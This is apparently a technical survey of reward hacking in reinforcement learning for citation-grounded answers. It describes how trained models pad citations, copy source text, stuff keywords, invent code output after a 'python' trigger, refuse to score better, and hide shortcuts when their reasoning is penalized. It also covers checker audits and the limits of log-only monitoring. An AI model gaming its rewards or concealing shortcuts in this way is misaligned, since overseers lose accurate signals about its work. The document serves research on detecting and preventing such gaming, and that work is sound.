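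The checker also accepts sentences more often when they resemble the passages. Among authored sentences, it accepted 91.4% of the third that most resembled the passages and 74.8% of the third that least resembled them. Pham and colleagues saw the effect of this bias when they trained Qwen3.5-9B to prefer the better-supported answer in pairs that copied equally. The share of copied words still rose, from 38.8% to 44.9%.

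Models trained with Authored-Sentence Credit didn't exploit this gap. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, they wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained models, and their sentences didn't cluster just below the copying threshold. But training lasted only 922 steps, and models trained for longer might learn to exploit it.

A second loophole is that none of the three tests measures relevance. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. The trained model answers in four grounded sentences, and the last explains that jackpot winners can choose between a single payment and an annuity. That sentence is supported and authored, but it doesn't help answer the question. Goyal's model similarly drifted towards famous papers that fitted the question less well.

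Amatya and colleagues found the same incentive in Chen and colleagues' reward for long factual answers, which rises as an answer adds true but irrelevant claims. But the incentive had not visibly changed the model's behavior after a tenth of the original training. At that point, 36% of its biographies contained such claims, within the range of 36% to 46% for all methods that produced long answers. Chen and colleagues' own tests suggest that a relevance term is worth having. When they rewarded only the share of supported claims, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 43.5% of comparisons. Adding a reward for detail lowered this to 36.9%, while adding one for relevance instead raised it to 54.4%.

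Finally, Authored-Sentence Credit discourages honest refusals. When the untrained models refused, the passages lacked the answer 85% of the time. The trained models answered most of those questions anyway. Gemma usually judged the refusal better, and the trained model's answer won only 32% of these comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

### With string rules, copying pays even more

Now replace MiniCheck with a rule that accepts a sentence only if it occurs word for word in the source. The rule accepts every fully copied sentence and practically no others, so $s_c = 1$, $s_a = 0$, and the formula becomes

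$$R = 0 + \rho\,(1 - 0) = \rho$$

The reward is the share of sentences the model copied. A looser rule that counts shared words has a milder version of the same bias. If it accepts all the copied sentences and 40% of those the model wrote itself, raising the copied share from 40% to 70% increases the reward by 0.18, four times as much as in the earlier example.

Adding a copy test doesn't fix such a rule. With literal matching, a sentence has to copy the source to pass the support test, and then it fails the copy test, so no sentence could earn credit. With word overlap, some sentences could earn credit, but the easiest way to pass both tests is to reorder the source's words. Authored-Sentence Credit therefore needs a support check that recognizes a paraphrase, which in practice means a trained model.

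*Copy Less, Ground More* tested a string-matching rule as part of the training reward, applying it to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A correct answer earned 1, and the program added 0.1 times the share of three-word runs in the reasoning that also occurred in the annotated evidence. With this rule, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 73.4 on four sets of questions about long texts, compared with 78.5 when the reward was for correct answers alone. On one of these sets, a larger model's reasoning grew from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens while the copied share hardly changed, so the model copied about twice as much text in total.

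The remedy was a penalty of 0.3 times the overlap with irrelevant text. With it, the smaller model's average rose to 81.3, and the larger model's reasoning shrank to 2,066 tokens. Two safeguards, both of which require labels, probably explain why penalizing copying worked better here than in Pham and colleagues' experiment. The penalty did not apply to copying useful evidence, and only a correct answer could earn the main reward, which discouraged refusals.

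### Rewarding keywords

A model need not copy whole sentences to satisfy a string rule. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One version of the reward gave credit for visual evidence. Before training, another model had listed what each image showed, in 19 entries on average. The program then compared the answer's content words, $C(y)$, with that list, $E$:

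$$e(y) = 1.5\,\sqrt{\frac{|C(y) \cap E|}{|E|}}$$

With 19 items on the list, an answer earns 0.34 for mentioning one, 0.69 for four, and 1.5 for all of them. The total reward includes half of this score and subtracts 0.01 per word. Adding all 19 items at one word each therefore raises the reward by about 0.75 − 0.19 = 0.56, regardless of what the answer claims about them.

A second term, meant to discourage invention, subtracts 1.6 times the share of content words that appear neither on the list nor in a reference answer. Adding listed keywords lowers this share and so reduces the penalty. An answer with two invented words out of ten loses 0.32, but the same answer with ten listed words added loses only 0.16.

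Yao and colleagues had a large model judge how often the trained models gamed the reward instead of doing the task, for example with needless refusals or generic replies. They compared these models with ones trained on a reward that had the same terms for refusing and for matching the reference answer, but no evidence terms.

| Model size (parameters) | Without evidence terms | With keyword evidence |
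|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The differences are small, between seven and eleven of the 320 test responses at each size, but they are all in the same direction. At the very least, the evidence terms produced no visible improvement.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the checker's reliability, because replacing the keywords with a model's judgment lowered the rate from 10.0% to 8.5% in another experiment. But that experiment used questions about charts, so both the task and the checker changed. The same model was also the judge in both training and the test. The evidence against keywords is therefore stronger than the evidence that a model judge would have solved the problem.

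A citation reward that counts how many of a source's key terms appear in a sentence would have the same weakness. Padding an answer with extra citations exploits a similar weakness.

### When copying is wanted

Some readers want the source's exact words. Changing "shall" to "may" in a statute changes the law, and a doctor may want a dose exactly as the guideline prints it. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) recommends training models to copy more. It finds that answers with more copying contain fewer fabrications, and argues that copied text serves as its own evidence. With only 365 training examples, its method improved results by 12.2% to 24.5% on FaithEval, which tests whether models stick to the text they are given.

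Pham and colleagues regard this same correlation as a loophole. They accept that some applications call for verbatim quotation, and add that an ordinary support reward already produces it. That seems to overrate the ordinary reward. In their own experiment it produced answers of 14 words and lowered exact match by 18 points, so the results would not be useful to a lawyer either.

A better approach is to ask the model only for quotations. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a system for answering questions about research papers, instructs a model to return only unaltered passages, with the most relevant first, or an empty list if nothing fits. A string comparison can enforce exact quotation, but choosing the right passages remains difficult.

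An exact quotation can still mislead when an answer applies it to the wrong case. For their clinical questions, Zhang and colleagues told their judge to reject a claim that reuses a quotation's words but attaches them to a different condition or comparison. For example, an answer might offer a sentence about treating adults as advice for children. The string check in *GRACE* allows gaps in a quotation and can't detect whether the omitted text contained an exception.

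When an answer needs both quotation and explanation, the developer can have the model put quotations in marked fields. The checker then compares those fields word for word with the source and leaves them out of the count of supported sentences. This lets the model quote as much as the task requires without raising the score for its own writing. The model could still fill the fields with exact but useless quotations, so the reward needs a separate test of relevance.

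## How padded citations exploit an over-generous checker

A model can also add useless citations to useful ones. Suppose it writes that repairs to the Saltmere trams cost £90,000 and cites the council's accounts, which contain that figure, along with seven unrelated documents. A checker that tests only whether the cited documents jointly support the claim gives these citations full marks. Adding a document should never lower that score and sometimes raises it, so training favours citing everything the model retrieved.

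The harm this does with real documents is hard to measure because nobody can compute the ideal set of citations for a claim. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore studied a task in which a program can compute that set.

### A task with a known right answer

In the study's task, a set of access rules decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as sending an email. Each case has ten features, including the user's role, the user's login status and the destination of the data. The features can combine in 124,416 ways, and a program stores the decision for every combination. The model reads the rules, one case and the decision, then explains the decision in two to four sentences. Another program uses fixed patterns to list the features that the explanation cites. These citations refer to features of a case rather than documents, but a model can pad them in the same way.

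The scoring uses four definitions:

- A set of features is sufficient if their values settle the decision, whatever values the other features take.
- A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set with nothing to spare: without any one of its features, it would no longer settle the decision. A case can have several.
- Precision, $P$, is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason.
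- Recall, $R$, is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites. If there are several such reasons, the program uses the one that gives the highest share.

The program finds the minimal sufficient reasons by brute force. Ten features have 1,024 subsets. For each subset, the program holds those features at their values in the case and looks up the decision for every combination of the others. If the decision never changes, the subset is sufficient. The program starts with the smallest subsets and skips any that contain a subset it has already found to be sufficient.

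The exact reward is the F1 score,

$$r^* = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

minus penalties for running too long or stating the wrong decision.

Suppose the only minimal sufficient reason the rules block a message is that the sender is an intern, has not logged in, and is writing to a public address. The table compares three explanations under the exact reward and two simpler checkers. One simpler checker tests only whether the cited features are sufficient, with partial credit if they nearly are, and the other scores only recall.

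| Features cited | Precision | Recall | Exact reward | Sufficiency only | Recall only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three that decide | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of the three | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | below 1 | 0.67 |
| The three and five others | 0.375 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |

The exact reward ranks the incomplete explanation above the padded one. Both simpler checkers rank the padded explanation higher and give it the same score as the perfect one. The last row has the same figures as a real answer from late in training, in which the model cited eight features when only three mattered. That answer scored 1.00 on the sufficiency checker and 0.55 on the exact reward.

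### What the model learned from each checker

Arunkumar and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on example explanations, after which it scored 0.731 on 96 cases governed by rules it had never seen. From that starting point, they trained it for 150 steps with groups of eight answers, using a different checker as the reward in each run. They also scored every answer with the exact reward in the background, so they could compare the checker's score with the true score at each step.

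Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another, a mean of 0.871. The model also became more selective, and in the first run the number of features it cited fell from 5.3 to 3.9.

With the sufficiency checker, the reported score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its citations, going from 6.0 cited features to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in a second. Its explanations got slightly shorter, so a limit on length would not have prevented the padding.

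The recall-only checker had much the same effect. It reported 0.974 when the true score was 0.692, and the number of cited features rose from 6.1 to 7.4. Since the two checkers use different formulas, the fault is probably that neither penalizes irrelevant citations.

A checker that tested only whether the explanation stated the right decision caused a different problem. Nearly every answer passed, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal, and the true score gradually fell to 0.714.

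### Ranking errors and generous errors

Much of this could have been predicted from the checkers alone. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test explanations with citations of known types, such as complete, partial, padded and irrelevant, then ran each checker on them and computed two numbers.

The first is selection error, the probability that the checker scores the worse of two explanations higher when their true scores differ. A tie counts as half an error. In the table above, the recall-only checker correctly ranks the perfect explanation above the incomplete one, gives the perfect and padded ones the same score, and wrongly ranks the padded one above the incomplete one. Its selection error on these three pairs is (0 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5.

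The second number is the signed gap, which is the checker's score minus the true score, averaged over the answers. For the recall-only checker, it is about +0.11 on the same three explanations. A checker with a positive gap is optimistic, meaning it overrates answers on average, and one with a negative gap is pessimistic.

The table shows both numbers, measured on the kind of rules used in training, and the true score after training. It gives both results where there were two runs.

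| Checker used as the reward | Selection error | Signed gap | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% at random | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% at random | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
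| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model lists the features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Checkers with a selection error below 0.1 did little harm, even when their scores were far off. By the end of training, the checker without an access rule scored answers too low by 0.31 in one run and 0.38 in the other. An error of the same size in every score cancels out in GRPO.

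The run that used a language model as the checker was a good test of the method. At the start of training, this checker gave an average score of 0.884 when the true score was 0.731, so the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. The audit instead found a low selection error and a slightly negative gap. As the audit suggested, the run ended at about the same level as the run trained on the exact reward, although a single run is weak evidence.

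Arunkumar and colleagues also fitted a formula to the damage, which they define as the mean true score of the exact-reward runs minus that of the run in question:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Here $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps that carried a signal. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first sufficiency run, $s$ was 0.209 and $u$ was 0.547, so the predicted damage was 0.207, compared with a measured 0.204. They conclude that an optimistic checker does 2.3 times as much harm as a pessimistic one for the same ranking error that reaches the policy.

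That conclusion depends heavily on $u$. Fitting their published figures with selection error alone gives constants of about 0.60 for optimistic checkers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, so over a whole run the optimistic checkers did no more harm than the pessimistic ones relative to their selection error. The table also shows that the recall-only checker and the one that misread 15% of features had almost the same selection error and did similar damage, but the recall-only checker did it in half as many effective steps because its scores were so often tied.

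### What held up in other experiments

The researchers then rewrote the training program for different hardware and varied the model, the starting point and the numerical precision. In all ten comparisons, the sufficiency checker led to a lower true score than the exact reward, and the model cited more features. The score difference exceeded two standard errors in seven of the ten.

The new runs give better evidence that optimism matters. The recall-only checker caused 0.122 of damage, compared with 0.018 for the checker that misread 15% of features, even though their selection errors were nearly equal. This comparison needs no correction for steps without a signal.

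The size of the damage did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 for the sufficiency checker in the original experiments but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The formula had predicted 0.311 for the first new run, but the result was 0.084. The researchers tested several explanations, including the number of weights they trained, the precision of those weights and the amount of training, but none accounted for the difference. With a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, the damage was negligible at first but rose to 0.087 when the researchers fine-tuned the model more beforehand. A policy may need some skill at the task before it can exploit the checker effectively.

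The audit therefore seems useful for ranking checkers, but it can't predict how much harm a given checker will do. It is also more informative about the second set of experiments than the first, because the selection errors in the formula date from after the original training runs. None of the trained models had more than four billion parameters.

Padding also carried over to new material. Without further training, the model that had learned to pad explained decisions under five public access policies from real software. It had the highest recall of the six models tested, 0.965, and one of the lowest precision scores, 0.702. Its F1 score of 0.779 was also the highest, but the differences in F1 were within the margin of error. These policies have between three and ten features. Even the exact reward can be too generous to padding when a policy has few features, because citing them all lowers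 F1 only slightly. For example, if two out of three features decide a case, an explanation that cites all three has a precision of 0.67 and still gets an F1 of 0.8.

### Can a policy over-optimize a deterministic reward?

Some researchers regard computed rewards as more or less immune to reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi cite a review by Srivastava and Aggarwal, which presents such rewards as effectively eliminating the problem because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. They also cite a paper on the training method PRIME, which calls exact matching unhackable. The idea behind this view is reasonable. A learned reward model contains mistakes that nobody chose and nobody can list, and a policy trained hard enough against it tends to find them. A checker with no learned parts does not have that source of mistakes.

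The sufficiency checker is a counterexample to the general claim. It has no trained parameters, and it correctly computed whether the cited features settled the decision. The policy still raised the reported score while the true score fell. The mistake was choosing sufficiency as the test, since the program itself had no bug to exploit.

A program error, one of two kinds of checker error, occurs when the code doesn't do what its designer specified. Gupta and Joshi report that one mathematics checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. A citation checker that deletes punctuation also has a program error, because it treats £1.5 million and £15 million as equal. Engineers can find such errors by testing the code against its specification, and then fix them.

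In a specification error, the code does exactly what its designer asked, but the request leaves out something that matters, so more accurate code doesn't help. Even Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, only certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, and Gupta and Joshi point out that this statement may not capture the intended problem. They also describe an experiment by Helff and colleagues on logic puzzles in which a model had to work out a general rule. The checker tested only whether the model's answer gave the right label for each example. Models learned to list the labels without finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. When a stricter checker also tested the structure of the answer, the reported and true scores did not diverge.

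Better judges have the same limitation. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained a model on lists of criteria for good medical answers. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Even so, other judges who compared the answers without the list preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of the questions. The problem was evidently the criteria themselves, since the strong judge had applied them properly.

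A penalty can also be misspecified. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about training pressure on a model's written reasoning. According to the passage, this pressure made the model discuss shortcuts less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Defenders of deterministic rewards are right that if a rule tests exactly the property the developer wants, and the code is correct, raising the reward improves that property. A retrieval check meets these conditions if the developer only wants the model to cite documents it retrieved. But if the developer wants well-supported claims and uses the retrieval check as a stand-in, the reward can rise without the claims becoming better supported.

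Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term to counter padding. For documents, a simple version would delete each citation in turn and count it as padding if the others still support the claim. This fails when sources overlap. If the council's accounts and a newspaper both give the £90,000 figure, the claim survives the deletion of either one, so the test would count both as padding. The definition of a minimal sufficient reason avoids this because each source is sufficient by itself, so both count as relevant. However, the checker may have to test every combination of the cited documents, which means up to seven support checks for a claim with three citations and up to 255 for one with eight. A cap on citations per claim would therefore also greatly reduce the computation.

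### How much error can training tolerate?

Every real checker makes some mistakes, and researchers appear to disagree about how many are acceptable. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using a set of tests as the checker. In the main experiment, they deliberately reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score on new problems stayed within one point of the 89.0 it reached without errors. At 30% it was about two points lower, and from 40% it dropped substantially.

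Other papers cite this study as evidence that 15% noise does little harm, but Plesner and colleagues say they have not established a general threshold. They used only 90 test problems, and at 20% noise the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The algebra explains why the model could still learn. If the checker reverses every result in a group, each reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$, so each advantage $A$ becomes $-A$. When this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

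$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1 - 2p)A$$

When 20% of the groups are reversed, the policy still gets 60% of the original signal, in the right direction. At 50%, the reversed groups cancel out the others, and no signal remains on average.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied checker errors that follow a pattern, such as the flaw with the word "python". They trained two models to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can compute, and added one kind of error at a time to the checker. The table shows the share of new sums each model solved on a single attempt.

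| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
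| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Qwen lost less than four points when the checker accepted a random half of all wrong answers, but it lost more than 20, or nearly all it had, when the checker accepted only the wrong answers that contained one particular word.

The difference is whether the policy can exploit the error. If a checker accepts wrong answers at random, rewording a wrong answer doesn't make it more likely to pass. Across many groups, these passes favor no particular habit, so they mostly weaken the signal. If the checker always accepts wrong answers that contain "python", every such pass reinforces the habit of including that word, and the effect accumulates.

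The effect of a flaw also depends on how reliably it works. Suppose a wrong answer with the trigger word passes with probability $q$, while a right answer always passes. For an answer with the trigger word, being right then raises the chance of passing by $1 - q$, which is zero when $q$ is 1. A lower $q$ leaves more reward for being right, which helps explain why the models ignored a flaw that worked only half the time. When Egashira and colleagues set $q$ to 0.8 for "python", training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely.

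Some words did more damage than others because of the habits the models learned with them. "Certainly" appeared alongside mostly correct working, so a model could adopt the word and still do the sum. With "python", the models learned to write code they couldn't run and then make up the output. For the sum above, one model answered −33.054 instead of 79.637.

How common a habit is before training also matters. The phrase "reason step by" occurred in 12.8% of OLMo's initial answers. When the checker accepted every answer that contained it, the model learned to repeat its instructions over and over, and its true score fell to 2%. "Let me verify" was just as bad a sign but occurred in only 5.9% of initial answers. The model stopped using it and reached 89%. This may be why padding increased so easily in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments, since their model already cited more features than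 it needed before reinforcement learning.

A checker with a lower overall error rate can even produce worse results. Results were worse when a checker accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, than when it accepted them on both sides, although the one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. A one-sided tolerance seems to push the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

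Consistent false negatives also change what a policy learns, but usually with less harm to accuracy. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. OLMo added repetitive English words, which made the language detector misclassify its answers. Neither habit makes a math answer wrong, but a model's citations get worse if it learns to avoid books that are missing from an index.

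Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the two sides mostly describe different errors. Random errors usually slow learning down, while false positives that the policy can learn to trigger lead to a plateau or collapse. They add an intermediate group of consistent errors that the policy can't trigger on demand. For example, incomplete tests for Python programs raised one model's training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed its accuracy on new problems. Wrong reference answers, taken from the model's own mistakes, lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the answer key and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it.

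This reading fits the evidence well, but it doesn't make random errors safe in general. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors, but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the overall findings may depend heavily on one model family. The training method also matters. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments, the checker that misread 15% of features led to a true score of 0.678 in one run, but 0.083 with an earlier version of the training program that didn't limit the size of each update.

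An error rate is also hard to interpret without its unit. Misreading 15% of features affects about 80% of explanations when each case has ten features. A citation checker's mistakes add up in the same way over an answer with many citations.

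## Testing the checker before and during training

Engineers test a program by giving it inputs whose correct output they know, and they can test a citation reward the same way, without a training run. They edit a saved answer so that exactly one thing becomes wrong, then compute the reward again. If the score doesn't fall, GRPO won't discourage that fault, and if the score rises, training will encourage it.

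### Three edits to a saved answer

In HERALD, Liu and colleagues ran this test on a reward for models that search. The reward adds up scores for answer quality (with a weight of 1.15), grounding (1.05) and meeting the output constraints (0.30). It subtracts 0.80 for each invalid action, about 0.08 for each of seven fault flags that the answer raises, and small amounts for searching and for length. They made three edits:

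- Delete every search and its results, but leave the answer and its citations alone.
- Replace a citation's identifier with one that doesn't exist.
- Replace a citation with a real passage that the model never retrieved. In the Saltmere answer, this would mean citing the unopened transport survey instead of the council minutes.

The saved answers were Qwen3-8B's responses to three sets of multi-step questions. Liu and colleagues kept only the cases in which an edit introduced only the intended fault, because an answer that already has the fault can't be used to test whether the reward detects it. That left 593 questions. For the swap, a program ranked up to eight replacement passages by how many words they shared with the question and the answer.

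The table shows how often the edited answer scored at least as high as the original. "Top-ranked swap" uses the program's first choice, and "worst swap" uses whichever of the eight passages scored highest.

| Reward | Searches deleted | Identifier invented | Top-ranked swap | Worst swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 0 | 0 | 4.30% | 6.66% |
| Base, plus 1.2 off for citing an unretrieved passage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
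| Base, plus a penalty for each of the three faults | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger bundle of penalties | 0 | 0 | 1.69% | 3.37% |

The base reward already handled two of the faults. Deleting the searches avoids the deduction for searching but raises two flags, which carry a larger deduction. The base reward did not handle the swap, but adding the membership penalty fixed this. When Liu and colleagues tested all eight combinations of the three penalties, those that included the membership penalty had no failures, and the rest failed as often as the base reward.

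With no failures in 593 questions, the true failure rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/593}$, or 0.50%, at 95% confidence.

The worst swap still succeeded in 4.0% of cases with a penalty of 0.3 and in 3.2% with a penalty of 0.6. The largest gain from any swap under the base reward was 0.81375, so a penalty above that would have stopped every swap from succeeding on these answers, though not necessarily on new ones.

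A developer should also let the attack try more than once, because a policy gets many tries during training. With a different search method for replacements, the worst swap scored at least as high as the original under the base reward in 4.38% of cases when the program had one passage to choose from and in 13.74% when it had sixteen. The membership penalty remained effective throughout. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern in software, where an attacker got a known-bad patch past the tests on 18.4% of sampled tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts.

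### How more penalties reopened the gap

The larger bundle did worse than the single penalty alone, even though it included that penalty. The bundle also subtracted 0.8 if the answer cited a passage that the dataset's annotators had not marked as evidence. In one saved case, the original answer cited such a passage, and the edit replaced it with one that avoided the 0.8 deduction but that the model had never retrieved.

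| Reward | Change in score after the swap |
|---|---|
| Base reward | +0.81375 |
| With the 1.2 penalty for an unretrieved passage | −0.38625 |
| With the 0.8 penalty removed by the swap as well | +0.41375 |

The base gain is consistent with a rise of 0.775 in the grounding score, which has a weight of 1.05, and no net change from everything else. The membership penalty is larger than that gain. But the edit also fixes the other fault, which restores 0.8, enough to make the swap a net gain again.

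Adding a penalty makes a reward safer against an edit only if the edit never removes the penalized fault. In the larger bundle, 13.92% of the worst swaps succeeded when the original answer had incurred the 0.8 penalty, and only 0.22% when it hadn't. A developer who looked only at the average loss would have missed this and chosen the bundle, because swaps lost an average of 2.13 points under the bundle and 1.69 under the single penalty.

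The bundle also penalized about a quarter of the original answers that followed all the basic rules, mostly because it treated the annotators' incomplete list of evidence as complete.

### Edits for other faults

HERALD covers faults in retrieval. The failures in earlier sections suggest several more edits for a citation reward:

- Remove every citation. This would have revealed the flaw in Goyal's reward before training.
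- Add seven irrelevant citations to a claim that already has a good one.
- Drop "not" from a quotation.
- Replace a good answer with a refusal. Pham and colleagues' copy penalty would probably have failed this test.

Some edits, such as rewording a supported sentence or deleting a correct DOI, should not change the score. Testing with these edits reveals good citations that the checker rejects. Arunkumar and colleagues' selection error combines many such comparisons into one number, which helps in choosing between checkers, but the individual failures are more useful for repairing one.

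### Did the repaired reward train a better policy?

Liu and colleagues then trained two models from the same starting point, on the same questions and with the same random seed. One run used the base reward, and the other added the membership penalty. Each run generated about five million tokens over 912 updates. They then tested both models on 256 new questions from each of the three sets.

With the penalty, citation precision was 2.02 points higher (95% interval 0.46 to 3.56) and unsupported citations were 1.69 points lower (0.13 to 3.39). The share of correct answers rose by 1.43 points, but its interval includes zero. On one of the three sets, the researchers couldn't rule out a loss of more than two points, the limit they had set in advance.

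The penalty did not reduce citations of unretrieved passages. The model trained on the base reward never cited one in 3,840 test answers, and the model trained with the penalty did so in seven.

The better citations are hard to attribute to the penalty, which changed the advantages in only five of 7,296 groups. Two training runs can diverge after any small difference, and each reward was tested in only one run. The intervals cover variation between questions, not between runs. The audit is good evidence about the reward, but it is still mostly unknown whether a reward that passes the audit trains a better policy.

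### What to track during training

The most important measurement during training is the score from a held-out checker, which never contributes to the reward. If the reward rises and the held-out score doesn't, the policy has probably learned to satisfy the training checker rather than to cite better. Pham and colleagues used three held-out checkers, including a judge from a different model family. For a checker that looks up citations in an index, a second index would serve the same purpose.

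A few cheap counts then help to identify the problem.

| Kind of hacking | What changes | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | citations per answer rise | length stays level or falls |
| Copying | copied share rises, answers shrink | refusals can fall to zero |
| Empty sentences | more sentences pass with only the question as evidence, answers shrink | copied share can stay level |
| Refusing | refusals rise | copied share and error rate both fall, which looks like progress |
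| Saturation | most training steps carry no signal | the reward is at its maximum |

No single measure detects all five shortcuts, so a developer has to track several together, ideally with thresholds set before training. Pham and colleagues compared each trained model with the untrained one. They counted a shortcut when the copied share, the share of empty sentences or the refusal rate rose by more than three points, or when answers fell below 85% of the untrained model's length. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but their own method showed no shortcut on the first three measures at any margin from one to ten points.

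The tracking has to continue for the whole run. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments, the padding models' citation counts left the range of all the other runs within the first third of training. Other problems start too late for a 100-step pilot to catch. Gupta and Joshi cite a logic checker whose score diverged from the true score at about step 250, and a trained judge whose score did so at about step 450.

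### Measuring exploitation with stronger judges

A held-out score shows that something is wrong but not how much of the recent progress is false. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the study of medical answers mentioned earlier, presents a way to measure the false share. In that study, a language model scored each answer against a list of criteria.

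Every 25 steps, they had the policy answer the same 300 questions and looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then judged the same answers. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

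Suppose 40 test questions that failed the citation support check 25 steps ago now pass it, no question that passed then fails now, and the whole panel rejects the support in 26 of the 40. The exploitation rate is 65%, so most of the apparent progress is false. The rate covers only new credits, so it leaves out mistakes the checker was already making before this stage of training. It is also more likely to be too low than too high, because all three panel members must reject a criterion for it to count.

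| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training (medicine, science) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15% to 21%, no trend | 19% to 28%, no trend |

The medical model's result on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weaker judge's score did not reflect this decline and was still at or near its peak when training ended.

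The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal shares. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer never stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, in almost the same proportions. All three kinds have counterparts in citations, such as a source that supports half of a claim, and an engineer can plant examples of each in saved answers before training.

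Calling a panel of three large models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no judge. The policy writes ten answers to a question with the criteria in its prompt. The program then measures how much less probable those answers are for the same policy without the criteria. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. Within each run, the measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. A developer could try the same with citation rules in the prompt, though the experiments covered only medical and science questions.

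A stronger panel can still miss a fault in the criteria. Here, 90.2% of the criteria's weight was on things an answer should contain. After training with the stronger judge, the same three panel models rated the medical answers without using the criteria. On a seven-point scale, the answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. At least some of the held-out judging should therefore be done without the reward's criteria.

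### Why the training log is not enough

Monitoring the training log alone takes fewer resources than adding a second checker, but it cannot guarantee to detect bad answers that the checker accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. The result holds even if the log contains every question, answer and reward, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

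The proof compares two possible worlds. In one, every citation the checker accepts is good. In the other, some of the accepted citations are bad. The checker, the starting model and the random numbers are the same in both. Training then goes as follows:

1. Both worlds start with the same model and an empty log.
2. The random numbers are the same, so the model gets the same question and writes the same answer.
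3. The checker gives the same reward, because it applies the same rule to the same text.
4. The update is therefore the same, and both worlds return to step two with identical models and identical logs.

The logs are identical in both worlds, so a monitor that uses only the log gives the same result in both, however long or detailed the log is. It either raises a false alarm in the first world or misses the bad citations in the second.

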